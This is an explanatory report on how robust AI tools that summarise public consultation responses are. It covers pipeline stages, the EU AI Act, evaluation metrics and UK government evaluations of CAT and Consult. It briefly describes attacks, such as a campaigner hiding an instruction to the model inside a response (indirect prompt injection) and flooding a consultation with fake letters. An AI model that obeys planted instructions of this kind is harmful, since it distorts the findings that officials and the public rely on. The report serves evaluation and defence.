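# Robustness of AI systems that analyse large volumes of text: errors, misinterpretations and attacks

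## What does it mean for an AI system that reads large volumes of text to be robust?

Governments, companies and researchers use AI to read more documents than a small team could get through in the time available. These systems usually produce a list of themes, a count for each theme and a written report. Robustness is the degree to which such a system maintains its performance when the documents are messy, unusual or hostile, such as a badly scanned letter, a sarcastic one, or one written to change the result.

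The system reads text using a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next token (word piece) in a passage. Its developers have trained it further to follow written instructions. Four tokens cover roughly three English words. The instructions and documents must together fit within the model's context window, the limited number of tokens it can take in at one time.

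Suppose a city government proposes to close some residential streets to through traffic in the mornings and receives 10,000 written comments from the public. If each comment is 200 words long, the total is two million words, or about 2.7 million tokens. A model with a context window of one million tokens could process fewer than four in ten of the comments at once. The city therefore needs a text-analysis pipeline, a chain of steps that turns many documents into one report.

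### One response on its way through the pipeline

The city receives a scanned two-page letter from a home carer. She supports the closure only if carers who visit patients get an exemption. She adds that her neighbour calls the scheme a way to raise money. On the second page, she complains that the first bus leaves too late for her shift.

Intake turns the letter into plain text. Software has to recognise the characters in the scan, keep the pages in order and label them with the correct response number, the question answered and whether the respondent is an individual or an organisation. If the scanner skips page two, the complaint about the bus is lost, and nothing in the later stages shows that it existed.

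Splitting cuts long documents into pieces and groups short ones into batches that fit the context window. The carer's letter may well stay whole, but a 60-page submission from a bus company will be cut. An unlucky cut can put "I support the closure" in one piece and "only if" in the next. *Consult*, a tool from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), draws up a list of topics for each batch and then merges the lists.

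Retrieval picks the passages that the model will see. A tool that labels every response does not need it. It is used when an analyst asks a question, such as what care workers think of the scheme. Software then scores every piece of text by its similarity to the question and passes the top 50, say, to the model. The carer's response could rank 51st, and so never reach the model, because she describes her rounds without using the words "care worker".

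Labelling consists of theme generation, in which the model lists the themes in the responses, and theme mapping, in which it decides which of those themes each response mentions. Suppose theme A is exemptions for people who have to drive, theme B is the suspicion that the city wants the revenue, and theme C is poor bus services. A careful reader would label the carer's letter with A and C, but not B, because the carer is only passing on the neighbour's opinion.

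Aggregation turns labels into counts and percentages, and the percentages depend on the choice of denominator. If 1,240 people ask for exemptions, that is 12% of all respondents but 20% of the 6,200 who answered the question about exemptions. Somebody also has to decide how to handle duplicates. In the last step, writing, the model drafts the report from the counts, the labels and a selection of quotations. By then, all that remains of the carer's response is one unit in a total and perhaps half a sentence about supporters who wanted exemptions.

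### Errors, misinterpretations and attacks

The missing second page is an error, meaning a failure that nobody intended. Wrong counts are also errors, and so are fabrications, which are details in the report that appear in none of the responses.

A misinterpretation is an error in which the text reaches the model intact but the output gets its meaning, force, speaker or scope wrong. Examples include listing the carer as a supporter without mentioning her condition, or attributing to her another speaker's accusation that the city is greedy. Writing "care workers support the closure" is also a misinterpretation, because it generalises one person's view to a whole occupation. Misinterpretations are harder to spot than lost pages because the sentence in the report has a source, and the source contains most of the same words.

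An attack is a deliberate attempt to change a system's output by manipulating the text it reads. A campaigner writing to the city might hide a sentence addressed to the model in their response (indirect prompt injection), or send several hundred letters from residents who do not exist.

The classes differ by cause, which often can't be determined from the finished report. A count that is 300 too high looks the same whether the software counted some letters twice or somebody invented 300 people. Not every odd pattern is a failure, either. If 300 real residents copy a template from a campaign group, they have done nothing wrong, and the city has to decide how to count their letters.

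Researchers mostly distinguish two kinds of robustness. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes them as natural robustness, which concerns disturbances that arise by themselves, and adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to mislead. Misinterpretation doesn't fit neatly into either category. A sarcastic letter is an ordinary, undisturbed input, and a model that takes it literally is simply inaccurate. Robustness tests can miss such errors because they measure how much of a system's performance under standard conditions remains when conditions change. A tool that finds 30% of the themes in both clean and messy text shows no drop in performance, but it is still useless. Any claim of robustness therefore needs to include the baseline figure.

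### Official definitions

The European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI defined technical robustness broadly in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Robust systems "reliably behave as intended" while minimising unintentional harm and preventing unacceptable harm, including when people or other machines interact with them in a hostile way, according to the passage as quoted by PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection in research. The group divided the requirement into four parts: resilience to attack and security; a fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility. Reproducibility is a concern for the city because a language model can produce a somewhat different list of themes each time it runs on the same letters.

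The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a narrower definition. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework defines robustness, in words taken from an international vocabulary, as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances. NIST deals with attacks mainly under a separate heading, security and resilience. The technical report on neural networks that European standards bodies have adopted is worded more strongly than NIST's framework. According to Tamponi and colleagues, it refers to performance under "any circumstances", which no test could establish.

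Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings, and gives backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. These weaknesses include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. How well paragraph 5 fits a city's consultation is debatable, because a resident who plants an instruction in a response was authorised to send in text, though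 hardly to change the result.

The article gives no number. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, and Tamponi and colleagues object that providers get general objectives without metrics or thresholds. Tamponi and colleagues propose asking two questions about any system: robustness of what, and robustness to what? For the city, the first answer could be the themes the tool finds, the counts or the wording of the report, and one of these can stay stable while another changes. Answers to the second question include spelling mistakes, poor scans, mixed languages, very long submissions and planted instructions. A tool that handles spelling mistakes may fail on poor scans, so calling it "robust" means very little without answering both questions.

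### The AI Act's timetable, its missing standard and its reach

The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in Annex III, National Law Review reports. For systems inside products already covered by EU product rules, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues.

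The technical detail should come from harmonised standards, which give a provider that follows them a presumption of compliance. For robustness that standard was to be prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a European draft). In December 2025 Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), still described it as the future foundation for assessing accuracy and robustness. The plan has since changed. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet dated July, lists prEN 18229-2 under the title "Transparency". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's entry for the same draft, keeps the old title but has an abstract about transparency and a draft edition dated January 2027. DIN also lists a new Part 4, "Accuracy", and a new Part 5, "Robustness", both begun on 4 August 2026. Robustness now seems to have its own standard, at a very early stage, and prEN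 18229-2 seems unlikely to explain how to test for it.

The city's tool is very probably not high-risk. A stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists use cases in eight areas, including employment, public benefits, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, treat that list as exhaustive, and public consultations are not on it. The closest entry covers systems intended to influence elections or referendums. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, part of the examples that accompany the draft, excludes from that entry systems that "sociological agencies" use to collect, analyse and present information objectively, as long as the systems only inform.

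The same software can fall into a different risk class when another organisation uses it for a different purpose. The list of high-risk uses includes helping an immigration authority examine asylum applications and helping an employer select candidates from their letters. The classification is less clear for courts. Transcribing a hearing is not high-risk, but the European Commission thinks a system that also summarises or selects the key arguments could be.

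A provider can still claim an exemption for a listed use if the system performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or detecting duplicates. The European Commission interprets the Act as excluding systems that make value judgements from this exemption, for example those that mark material as "useful" or "less useful" or score it. Intake and filing would normally qualify. Retrieval is less clear, because the Commission accepts indexing and searching as preparatory work, but a step that forwards 50 passages and leaves the rest unseen comes close to the filtering it rules out. Providers also cannot obtain the exemption by splitting a pipeline into harmless modules if the combined output materially influences a decision about an individual, because the draft then assesses the chain as a whole. A human check at the end does not make a high-risk purpose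 low-risk.

For most consultation tools, then, Article 15 provides a vocabulary for discussing robustness and a model of good practice. How robust these tools are will depend on the tests their developers and buyers choose to run.

### Recall, precision, F1 and Cohen's kappa

Such tests need a score. Take the carer's letter again. A human reviewer assigns themes A and C, and the tool assigns only A.

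- Recall is the share of true items that the tool found. It found one of two, so recall is 0.5.
- Precision is the share of reported items that are true. The tool reported one theme and it was right, so precision is 1.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall). Here that is 2 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a tool cannot get a good F1 by labelling everything with every theme. Whether precision or recall matters more depends on the task. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children, where precision comes first because showing one harmful clip is worse than blocking several harmless cartoons, with a shoplifter detector, whose operators may accept false alarms to miss fewer thieves. In a consultation, low recall means that the report omits points people made,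 and low precision means that it attributes to them points they never made.

When a tester averages results over thousands of letters, the method of averaging can hide a tool's failure on a rare theme. Suppose 2,000 respondents mention exemptions and the tool catches 1,800 of them, while 20 mention wheelchair access and it catches none. Recall is 0.89 when pooled over all mentions (1,800 out of 2,020), but 0.45 when averaged across the two themes.

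All three scores treat the reviewer as correct. Where two readers may both be wrong, testers prefer a measure of agreement, and raw agreement flatters. If only 2% of responses mention a theme, a tool that never assigns it will agree with the reviewer 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader uses the label. For the tool that never assigns the theme, both are 0.98 and kappa is 0. Suppose instead that a more useful tool and the reviewer each assign theme A to 20 of 100 responses, and that 14 of these are the same responses. They agree on those 14 and on the 74 that neither labelled, so p_o is 0.88. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is then 0.20 / 0.32, or about 0.63, well below the observed agreement of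 0.88.

### The average case and the worst case

With a score, we can define robustness exactly. Let D be the collection of documents, f the pipeline and m the score of its output, such as F1. Let T be a set of alterations t that could happen to the documents, such as typing errors, lost accents, a changed order or an added paragraph. We can then define two quantities.

Average case: the sum over all t in T of p(t) × m(f(t(D))), where p(t) is the probability of each alteration.

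Worst case: the minimum over all t in T of m(f(t(D))).

Suppose T holds 100 equally likely alterations, of which 97 leave F1 at 0.80 and three lower it to 0.10. The average is 0.78, which is the sensible figure for accidents, because scanning errors and misspellings do not target the pipeline's weak points. An attacker who knows which three alterations do the damage will use one of them every time, so the tool's F1 against that attacker is 0.10. An attacker who does not know can try alterations at random, and 50 tries have a 78% chance of hitting at least one of the three.

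Each quantity is hard to measure in practice. The average depends on p(t), which has to be estimated, and a test set of neatly typed responses will make it too high. The worst case cannot be calculated for free text, because nobody can test every possible letter. Testers search for bad cases instead, but the true minimum may be lower than the lowest score they find. For text classifiers, some researchers ask how far an input can change before the label does. Tamponi and colleagues cite work that expresses this as a maximal safe radius around a text, measured in word substitutions.

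AESIA's guide to the Act contains a worked example of the averaging kind, for a system that classifies reports made to the authorities as true or false. The testers take equal numbers of each, replace a random 5% of the words with others from a general Spanish vocabulary, and check whether the classification stays the same. The guide calls this local robustness and notes that its guarantees extend only to the samples tested. In a 200-word letter, 5% is ten words. If one of the replaced words is "not", the correct classification may change, and an unchanged output would then be wrong. T should therefore contain only alterations for which the tester knows the correct output. Random replacement also gives little evidence of how the system would handle an attacker who chooses the ten words carefully.

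A pipeline that reads many documents can also be tested without a list of alterations, by adding a single response to the 10,000. This should change any count by at most one, or a hundredth of a percentage point of the total. If it changes the report's headline finding, something has gone wrong, whether by accident or on purpose.

### How losses compound

Scores for single steps are a limited guide to how well the whole chain performs. Suppose 1,000 of the responses raise a point relevant to an analyst's question, and each of four steps keeps most of the relevant responses that reach it. The rates are illustrative.

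| Step | Share kept | Mentions left |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | 98% | 980 |
| Retrieval | 90% | 882 |
| Labelling | 85% | 750 |
| Writing | 95% | 712 |

No step looks alarming on its own, but together the four steps keep only 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 71%. To keep 95% overall, four equally good steps would each have to keep 98.7%.

The multiplication assumes that losses are independent, so a letter that is hard to process at intake is no more likely than any other to be hard to process later. In practice, losses may well overlap, because a handwritten letter in two languages is difficult at every step. The chain keeps 85% of letters if the losses overlap completely, which is the rate of its weakest step, and 68% if every step loses different letters. Overlap improves the total, but it also means that the same people's letters are lost each time, which is a more serious problem for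 a consultation than the total.

The calculation covers only missed mentions, but pipelines also add false ones. If the labelling step wrongly gives the theme to 150 other letters, the count at that point is 900, made up of 750 true mentions and 150 false ones. That is fairly close to the real 1,000, although one label in six is wrong. A tester who compares only totals will miss this problem.

Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *PARIS*, describe their system of 15 specialised AI agents that writes literature reviews, from the research question to a draft manuscript. When they audited two complete runs, they found incomplete retrieval and counts that changed as one agent handed over to the next. In a review of chatbots and student learning, the collection held only one study from before 2023 until a human checkpoint prompted improvements that raised the number to 19. A better writing step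 would not have helped, because later steps cannot use a record that retrieval missed. Cruz and colleagues point out that most such systems are still designed and evaluated one stage at a time. In the city's case, evaluating the labelling step alone would have given a result of 85%.

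## How closely do tools already in government use match human readers?

The UK government has built two tools that do roughly what the city needs. The Department for Transport developed the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research. Horton (2026) reported in April, in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, that the department had rolled it out. DSIT's Incubator for AI built the second tool, Consult, which DSIT is still testing on a small number of live consultations and plans to roll out more widely in 2027. Local councils have also piloted PlanAI on responses to their development plans. According to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), PlanAI helps with large volumes of responses but does not replace the expertise of planning officers.

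The teams behind CAT and Consult have published evaluations comparing the tools' output with that of human readers. These evaluations give a baseline for performance on ordinary responses that nobody has tampered with. The scores depend heavily on whether the human readers had already seen the tool's answer.

### How CAT works

CAT generates themes by calling language models from Google's Gemini family several times. Each call simulates a separate analyst, taking the responses in batches and in a new random order and producing a list of themes. Further calls merge the lists and give each theme a title and description. CAT also looks for "golden insights", which are themes that only a few respondents mention but that matter for policy.

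Officials then read a random sample of responses and review the list of themes. They can reword, merge, split, delete or add themes, which took users 160 minutes per 100 responses on average. Finally, several models match the approved themes to each response, and CAT assigns a theme only if more than half of the models do. If two out of three models labelled the carer's response as accusing the city of wanting the revenue, CAT would record that accusation as hers.

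Voting removes mistakes that the models make independently. If three models each mislabel one response in five and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong about one time in ten, but voting doesn't help when all three misread the same response. Models do seem to have similar tendencies. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), five models and three trained human coders labelled messages from teachers. Even when all five models assigned a label, the coders had assigned it only 63% of the time. The models also agreed with one another more than with the coders. CAT's models all come from one family, so they probably share more mistakes than a mixed group would.

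### Blind and non-blind results for CAT

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) uses two designs. In the blind design, people analysed consultation responses without seeing CAT's output. In the non-blind design, officials working on live consultations started from CAT's output and changed whatever they disagreed with, and the evaluators compared the original output with the corrected version.

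| Measure | Blind | Reviewers saw CAT's output first |
|---|---|---|
| Theme generation, recall | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Theme generation, precision | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Theme mapping, recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Theme mapping, precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Theme mapping, F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Theme mapping, Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

(The evaluators calculated F1 for each response and then averaged, so it is not the harmonic mean of the two figures above it.)

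The blind test of theme generation covered 11 questions, for which people had listed 165 themes. CAT found 124 of them (75%), and its recall on single questions ranged from 57% to 85%. Half of the themes CAT proposed matched nothing on the human lists. The Department for Transport offers three possible reasons: the people had missed a real theme, they had noticed it but thought it minor, or the model had made it up. It did not establish how often each happened, because an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) did the matching. The judge scored an F1 of 0.8 on labelled examples, so the 75% is somewhat uncertain.

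The live figures for theme generation come from 32 questions and 198,000 responses, but those for mapping come from only seven questions and 720 responses. The two columns differ not only in what the reviewers had seen but also in the responses they cover. Some of the live pilots also ran on newer models, and they used officials' edits instead of an LLM judge to determine which themes counted as found. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the rise in mapping F1 from 0.75 to 0.93 comes from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one is shown. The Department for Transport acknowledges the risk of anchoring.

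The blind column better indicates how CAT would perform for the city without supervision. The other column shows how much officials felt they had to correct, which helps in planning staff time.

In the blind test, CAT found most of the mentions that people had found but added many others. Researchers who checked the live output described cases in which CAT "read too much between the lines" and a few in which it got a respondent's sentiment wrong. The developers could not use the probability that the model gave to its own answer to flag such cases, as they had hoped, because that probability was close to 100% for every label they tested, including the wrong ones.

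### Consult in Scotland and on benefits reform

Consult's first live consultation was about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* describes how the policy team edited Consult's list of themes, read all 2,207 responses and corrected the mapping where necessary. The reviewers could therefore see Consult's labels when judging them. DSIT reports an F1 score of 0.76, a median review time of 23 seconds and no changes to the labels for 60% of responses. The press release, *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, called the results "nearly identical" to those of officials. That fairly describes the order of the themes but not the labels, which reviewers changed for 40% of responses. The same release announced that officials would soon stop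 checking every response to major consultations.

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (27 August 2025) describes a later and much larger test, on the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation about health and disability benefits. In it, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to 17 questions. In a double-review phase, two people independently checked Consult's labels for the same 1,000 responses to each question. In a single-review phase, one person checked each response, up to 5,000 per question. The team also ran a smaller check after the consultation closed, in case late responses differed from early ones, and a separate test on responses submitted through a campaign website.

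| Responses | Phase | Comparison | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main consultation | Double review (17,000) | Reviewer and reviewer | 0.710 |
| Main consultation | Single review (70,738) | Consult and reviewer | 0.816 |
| Main consultation | After closing (3,400) | Consult and reviewer | 0.849 |
| Campaign | Double review (3,000) | Reviewer and reviewer | 0.48 |
| Campaign | Double review (3,000) | Consult and each reviewer | 0.46 and 0.42 |
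| Campaign | Single review (1,500) | Consult and reviewer | 0.86 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's labels matched the reviewers' labels more closely than the reviewers' labels matched each other. It bases this on two figures, 0.816 and 0.710, which come from different phases and different samples. Between the phases, policy experts gave feedback on the themes, and a revised list of themes could have made the second phase easier for everyone.

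The design also favours Consult because reviewers in both phases started from its labels. Suppose two reviewers each change the labels on 20% of responses, independently, and never make the same change. Consult then matches each reviewer on 80% of responses, but the reviewers match each other on only 64%.

Consult seems to have made few mistakes that a reviewer notices quickly. If it had made many, both reviewers would have corrected them in the same way and ended up closer to each other than to Consult. Reviewers worked quickly, with a median time of 19 seconds per response, though they spent longer on long answers. Overall they added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, so in their judgement Consult more often missed themes than assigned wrong ones.

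### The campaign responses

The written results give all three comparisons for the same responses only in the first campaign test. Consult did slightly worse there than a second human reviewer, although some of the confidence intervals overlap. All three scores are low. The reviewers could see the tool's labels and still disagreed with it and with each other, so anchoring does not guarantee a high score.

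Consult's F1 rose to 0.86 in the single-review phase. The Incubator for AI writes that performance "improved markedly" and calls the two results together encouraging, but it does not explain the rise. It says the campaign test followed the same structure as the main one, so experts may have revised the themes between the phases. The sample was also different, and the reviewers may have been different people. Each response had only one reviewer in the second phase, so there is no new figure for agreement between people. If clearer themes caused the rise in F1, that agreement would have risen too, and Consult might still be slightly behind it.

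Campaign responses can make up most of a consultation. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which also used Consult, received 50,114 responses to its call for evidence on the water sector in England and Wales. About 96% of them came through four campaigns. A city that expects organised campaigns should test Consult on a sample of its own campaign responses before relying on the 0.816 figure from the main benefits consultation.

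### How far suggestions move reviewers

Two experiments have directly measured anchoring on a model's labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked online crowd-workers to label quotes from community conversations. Five people labelled each quote, and the majority decided. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when scored against people who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against people who had. GPT-4's labels were identical in both cases, so the score rose only because the human labels changed. The number of quotes labelled with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions made the workers more confident but not faster.

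Crowd-workers may be easier to sway than officials who know the subject, but Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, found a similar shift among expert annotators. Their agreement with the model averaged 43.9% without its suggestions and 71.5% with them. Both experiments used models that are now old. A better model would presumably agree more with unassisted readers, so its suggestions would have less room to inflate agreement.

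People may anchor on each other's work too. When two researchers at the Department for Transport separately labelled 50 responses to one question, their kappa was 0.77. For two other questions, each reviewed a tenth of the responses the other had already labelled, and their agreement score was 0.99.

The non-blind design is defensible. The reviewers know the policy area, and a suggested label can draw their attention to a point they would have overlooked, so some of the extra agreement may reflect better reading. Neither the CAT nor the Consult evaluation can separate that benefit from deference to the tool.

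### Disagreement among human readers

Readers often disagree about themes, so no tool could score a perfect kappa of 1 against all of them. A fairer test compares the tool's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In the Department for Transport's figures for ten questions, overall kappa was 0.52 among the people and 0.56 between CAT and the people. This supports the department's claim that CAT performs comparably to human experts.

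On eight of those ten questions, however, the human readers were trained crowd-workers. The ninth question comes from a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine. CAT scored 0.92 there, against 0.75 between researchers, but its figure appears to come from the live pilot, in which researchers corrected labels that CAT had already assigned. On the last question, two of the department's own researchers worked without CAT's output. Their agreement with each other was 0.77, and CAT scored 0.60. One question with 50 double-labelled responses is limited evidence, and the two researchers had built their list of themes together, which helps agreement, but this is the only blind comparison with professional researchers among the ten.

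The government's figures for the water call for evidence are harder to interpret. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a press release, states that Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable, because Consult had two chances to match and each group had one. If a tool agreed with each group 59% of the time, independently, it would match at least one of them 83% of the time. The Department for Transport cites separate F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 from the same evaluation, which it says were higher than the agreement between the groups. Those scores are much better evidence for Consult than the 83% figure.

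Lower agreement with human coders also doesn't necessarily mean that a model's labels are worse. In the study by Liu and colleagues, a typical pair of human coders shared 52% of the labels that either had assigned to a message, while a typical human–model pair shared only 30%. An education expert who had not taken part in the labelling then compared pairs of label sets without knowing where each set came from. Among the 515 human–model pairs for which the expert had a preference, the expert chose the human labels 51.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The results differed widely between models, with the expert preferring Claude Opus 4.8's labels to the human coders' in 59% of cases and GPT-4o's in 40%. The expert strongly favoured the human coders on 15 labels, most of which depended on a purpose the teacher had implied but not stated.

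This was one expert judging one set of labels, and another might have sided with the human coders more often. Still, the result means that CAT's blind F1 of 0.75 does not show that a quarter of its labels are wrong, nor its non-blind 0.93 that nearly all are right. A source-blind comparison like this would answer the question that the published CAT and Consult figures leave open, and the city could run one on a few hundred responses.

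### Themes that mapping cannot recover

People supplied the list of themes for CAT's blind mapping test, so the F1 of 0.75 does not account for themes CAT would miss if it generated the list itself. If CAT finds 75% of the themes and 90% of the mentions of each, it captures about 68% of all mentions, assuming the themes it misses are as common as those it finds. The missed themes may well be rarer, in which case CAT loses fewer mentions but still misses whole concerns. The Department for Transport cites an experiment by Francis and colleagues (2024) in which language models had to generate the themes as well as map them, and the best F1 was 0.45.

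In response, the department concentrates staff time on reviewing themes and makes a formal check of the mapping optional. That seems the right priority, because one missing theme affects every response that mentions it. But the review can still miss less common themes. The department's worked example for deciding how many responses to read assumes that a main theme appears in at least 5% of responses, which would be 500 people in the city's consultation. Finding the views of smaller groups depends on the search for golden insights, and the blind test does not report results for rare themes separately.

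The evidence on whether Consult missed themes is indirect. Reviewers could mark a response "None of the above" if it raised a topic not on the list of themes, and they did so for 4.5% of responses. The Incubator for AI takes this as reassurance that no common theme was missing. At the same rate, 450 of the city's respondents would have raised a topic not on the list.

### Percentages and rankings

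Both teams reply that consultations are not meant to produce exact counts. Respondents choose to take part, so the share who mention a theme is a poor guide to the views of the wider public. The Department for Transport tells its analysts to write "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt", and it presents theme frequencies as estimates with confidence intervals. The Incubator for AI argues that whether the top theme drops to third place matters more than whether the tool counts it 280 or 300 times.

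CAT's confidence intervals do not account for labelling mistakes. CAT calculates them by repeatedly resampling the labelled responses, so they show only how much a percentage would vary with a different set of respondents. Suppose 2,000 of the city's 10,000 respondents ask for exemptions, and CAT's average recall and precision from the blind test apply to this theme. CAT would find 1,800 of them and wrongly add about 735 others, giving 25% when the true figure is 20%. The interval would extend less than one percentage point either side of 25%, so it would not include the true figure.

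The tools matched human readers more closely on how themes ranked by frequency. On the benefits consultation, reviewers' corrections moved themes by half a place on average. Of 140 themes, four moved more than two places and none moved more than three. The calculation leaves out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, and the corrected ranking is not independent of Consult's because reviewers started from its output. CAT's blind test gives more independent support, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order). The lowest was 0.51, on a question where most themes were about equally common.

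Some published results include rankings this close. In one table, the Independent Water Commission lists its third, fourth and fifth most common themes at 11%, 10% and 9% of 361 responses. About four responses separate each theme from the next, so a few labelling mistakes could change their order. Broad descriptions such as "a dominant view" would be safer here.

### Demographic accuracy checks

Both teams checked whether their tool was less accurate for some groups of respondents, and neither found a difference large enough to matter. The Department for Transport tested whether age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or first language predicted the F1 of a response, using 3,612 responses to three questions. Together, these characteristics explained almost none of the variation. Scores for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents were slightly higher than for white respondents, by less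 than three percentage points. People whose main language was not English scored one point lower, which could easily be due to chance.

All of those respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so they were comfortable writing online. Only 11 were aged 70 or over and only seven had no formal qualifications, too few to analyse either group. The sample included nothing like the carer's handwritten letter. The check also covered only mapping, so it would not show whether CAT had already left out a group's concerns when it drew up the themes.

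Consult's check used real respondents but compared them on only one characteristic, whether they reported a health condition or disability. F1 was 0.819 for those who did and 0.815 for those who did not. Reviewers marked "None of the above" at almost the same rate for both groups, which is some evidence that the generated themes covered both about equally well. However, the reviewers had again seen Consult's labels. If Consult mislabelled one group's responses in a plausible way and reviewers accepted the labels, the two scores would still look similar.

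### Resistance to attack

None of these scores measures resistance to attack. The Incubator for AI's four research questions concern agreement between people, agreement with Consult, the effect on headline findings, and disability status. The Department for Transport mentions attacks only in its list of future improvements. It says it is working on malicious survey responses intended to influence the model's analysis, but gives no results.

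## Why do errors grow with the number, length and format of documents?

The scores for CAT and Consult measure whether a tool picks the same themes as a person when given the text of a response. But text can be lost before the tool receives it, and a model that reads a lot of text at once makes mistakes it would not make with a single letter. Both problems are minor for one short typed comment. They get worse when the city adds scans, spreadsheets and 60-page submissions, and when it asks questions that depend on thousands of responses together.

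### Text extraction and splitting

A PDF records where each character sits on the page, but often not the reading order. Software that reads a two-column leaflet straight across will join parts of unrelated sentences. Tables are even easier to garble, because a number means little without its row and column. Suppose the bus company's submission has a table of passenger numbers before and during a trial closure. If extraction loses the column headings, the model receives the right numbers but no indication of which came first, and the report may describe a fall in passengers as a rise.

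Splitting a document can do the same damage by separating headings from the rows below them. Overlapping the pieces helps. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) trained a small model to read long documents in pieces, with a limit of 8,000 tokens at a time. Each piece includes every item that starts within it, and the model reads on, 200 tokens at a time, until the last item is complete. This keeps items whole without counting any twice, but it does not recover a heading or condition from ten pages earlier.

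A 1% failure rate at intake means one bad file in a batch of 100 and 100 bad files in a batch of 10,000. Staff could glance through 100 files to find the bad one, but they will not do this for 10,000.

### The same content in different file formats

Even when no text is lost, the file type can change the answer. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial document services the same content as plain text, Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), JSON (labelled fields) and CSV (a table with commas between the cells). The services had to make decisions, such as answering a medical exam question or predicting whether a credit card customer would default. Each service processed 250 cases from each of four datasets three times in every format, for a total of 48,000 runs.

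In 41.33% of cases, at least two formats led to different decisions. CSV usually did worst. On one set of healthcare records, average accuracy was 93.05% with plain text and 67.92% with CSV, and with Alibaba's service the gap reached 56 percentage points. In one case, GPT-4o correctly gave two patients equal priority when their records were in plain text. Given the same records as CSV, it gave one patient priority, citing the patients' jobs.

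Some of the 41% may be ordinary variation between runs, because the services sometimes gave different decisions on the same file. But that variation also depended on the format. OpenAI's service made the same decision in all three runs for over 95% of the healthcare cases in plain text, compared with 14% in CSV.

Average accuracy can hide the effect of format. Anthropic's service answered 55.43% of the exam questions correctly in Markdown and 57.16% in JSON, but its answers differed between the two formats on 16.14% of questions. Testers therefore have to compare individual answers across formats.

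Zhang and colleagues also tried two fixes. A majority vote over three runs of the same file reduced the disagreement between formats by only about seven percentage points, because the same parsing errors recur in every run. Converting every file to the service's best format beforehand removed nearly all the disagreement, but this was inevitable because every file then arrived in the same format. Accuracy is better evidence for conversion. It rose from 69.93% to 98.67% when OpenAI's service received the healthcare records in Markdown instead of CSV.

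The models were old or small (GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long), and Zhang and colleagues checked summaries of only 15 news articles, so the size of the effect may well differ for the city's tool. But survey websites usually export responses as CSV or Excel files, and the study had to leave out Excel because Google's service returned parsing errors. It would be safer for the city to open the export with ordinary code and pass the model the text of each response.

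### Missed retrieval

Most modern retrieval software scores similarity by turning the question and every passage into lists of numbers and comparing them. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested how stable the ranking is when a question's wording changes but its meaning does not. Spelling mistakes affected retrievers built on large language models less than older ones. Synonyms still caused problems for all the model families, and the effect of paraphrases depended on the dataset and was worst for short questions. All the retrievers tested were open-source, so the results may not apply to commercial ones.

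An analyst who asks about "care workers" could therefore receive a different set of 50 passages from a colleague who asks about "home carers". Li and colleagues reworded only the questions, not the documents, but differences in how residents word their letters could have the same effect.

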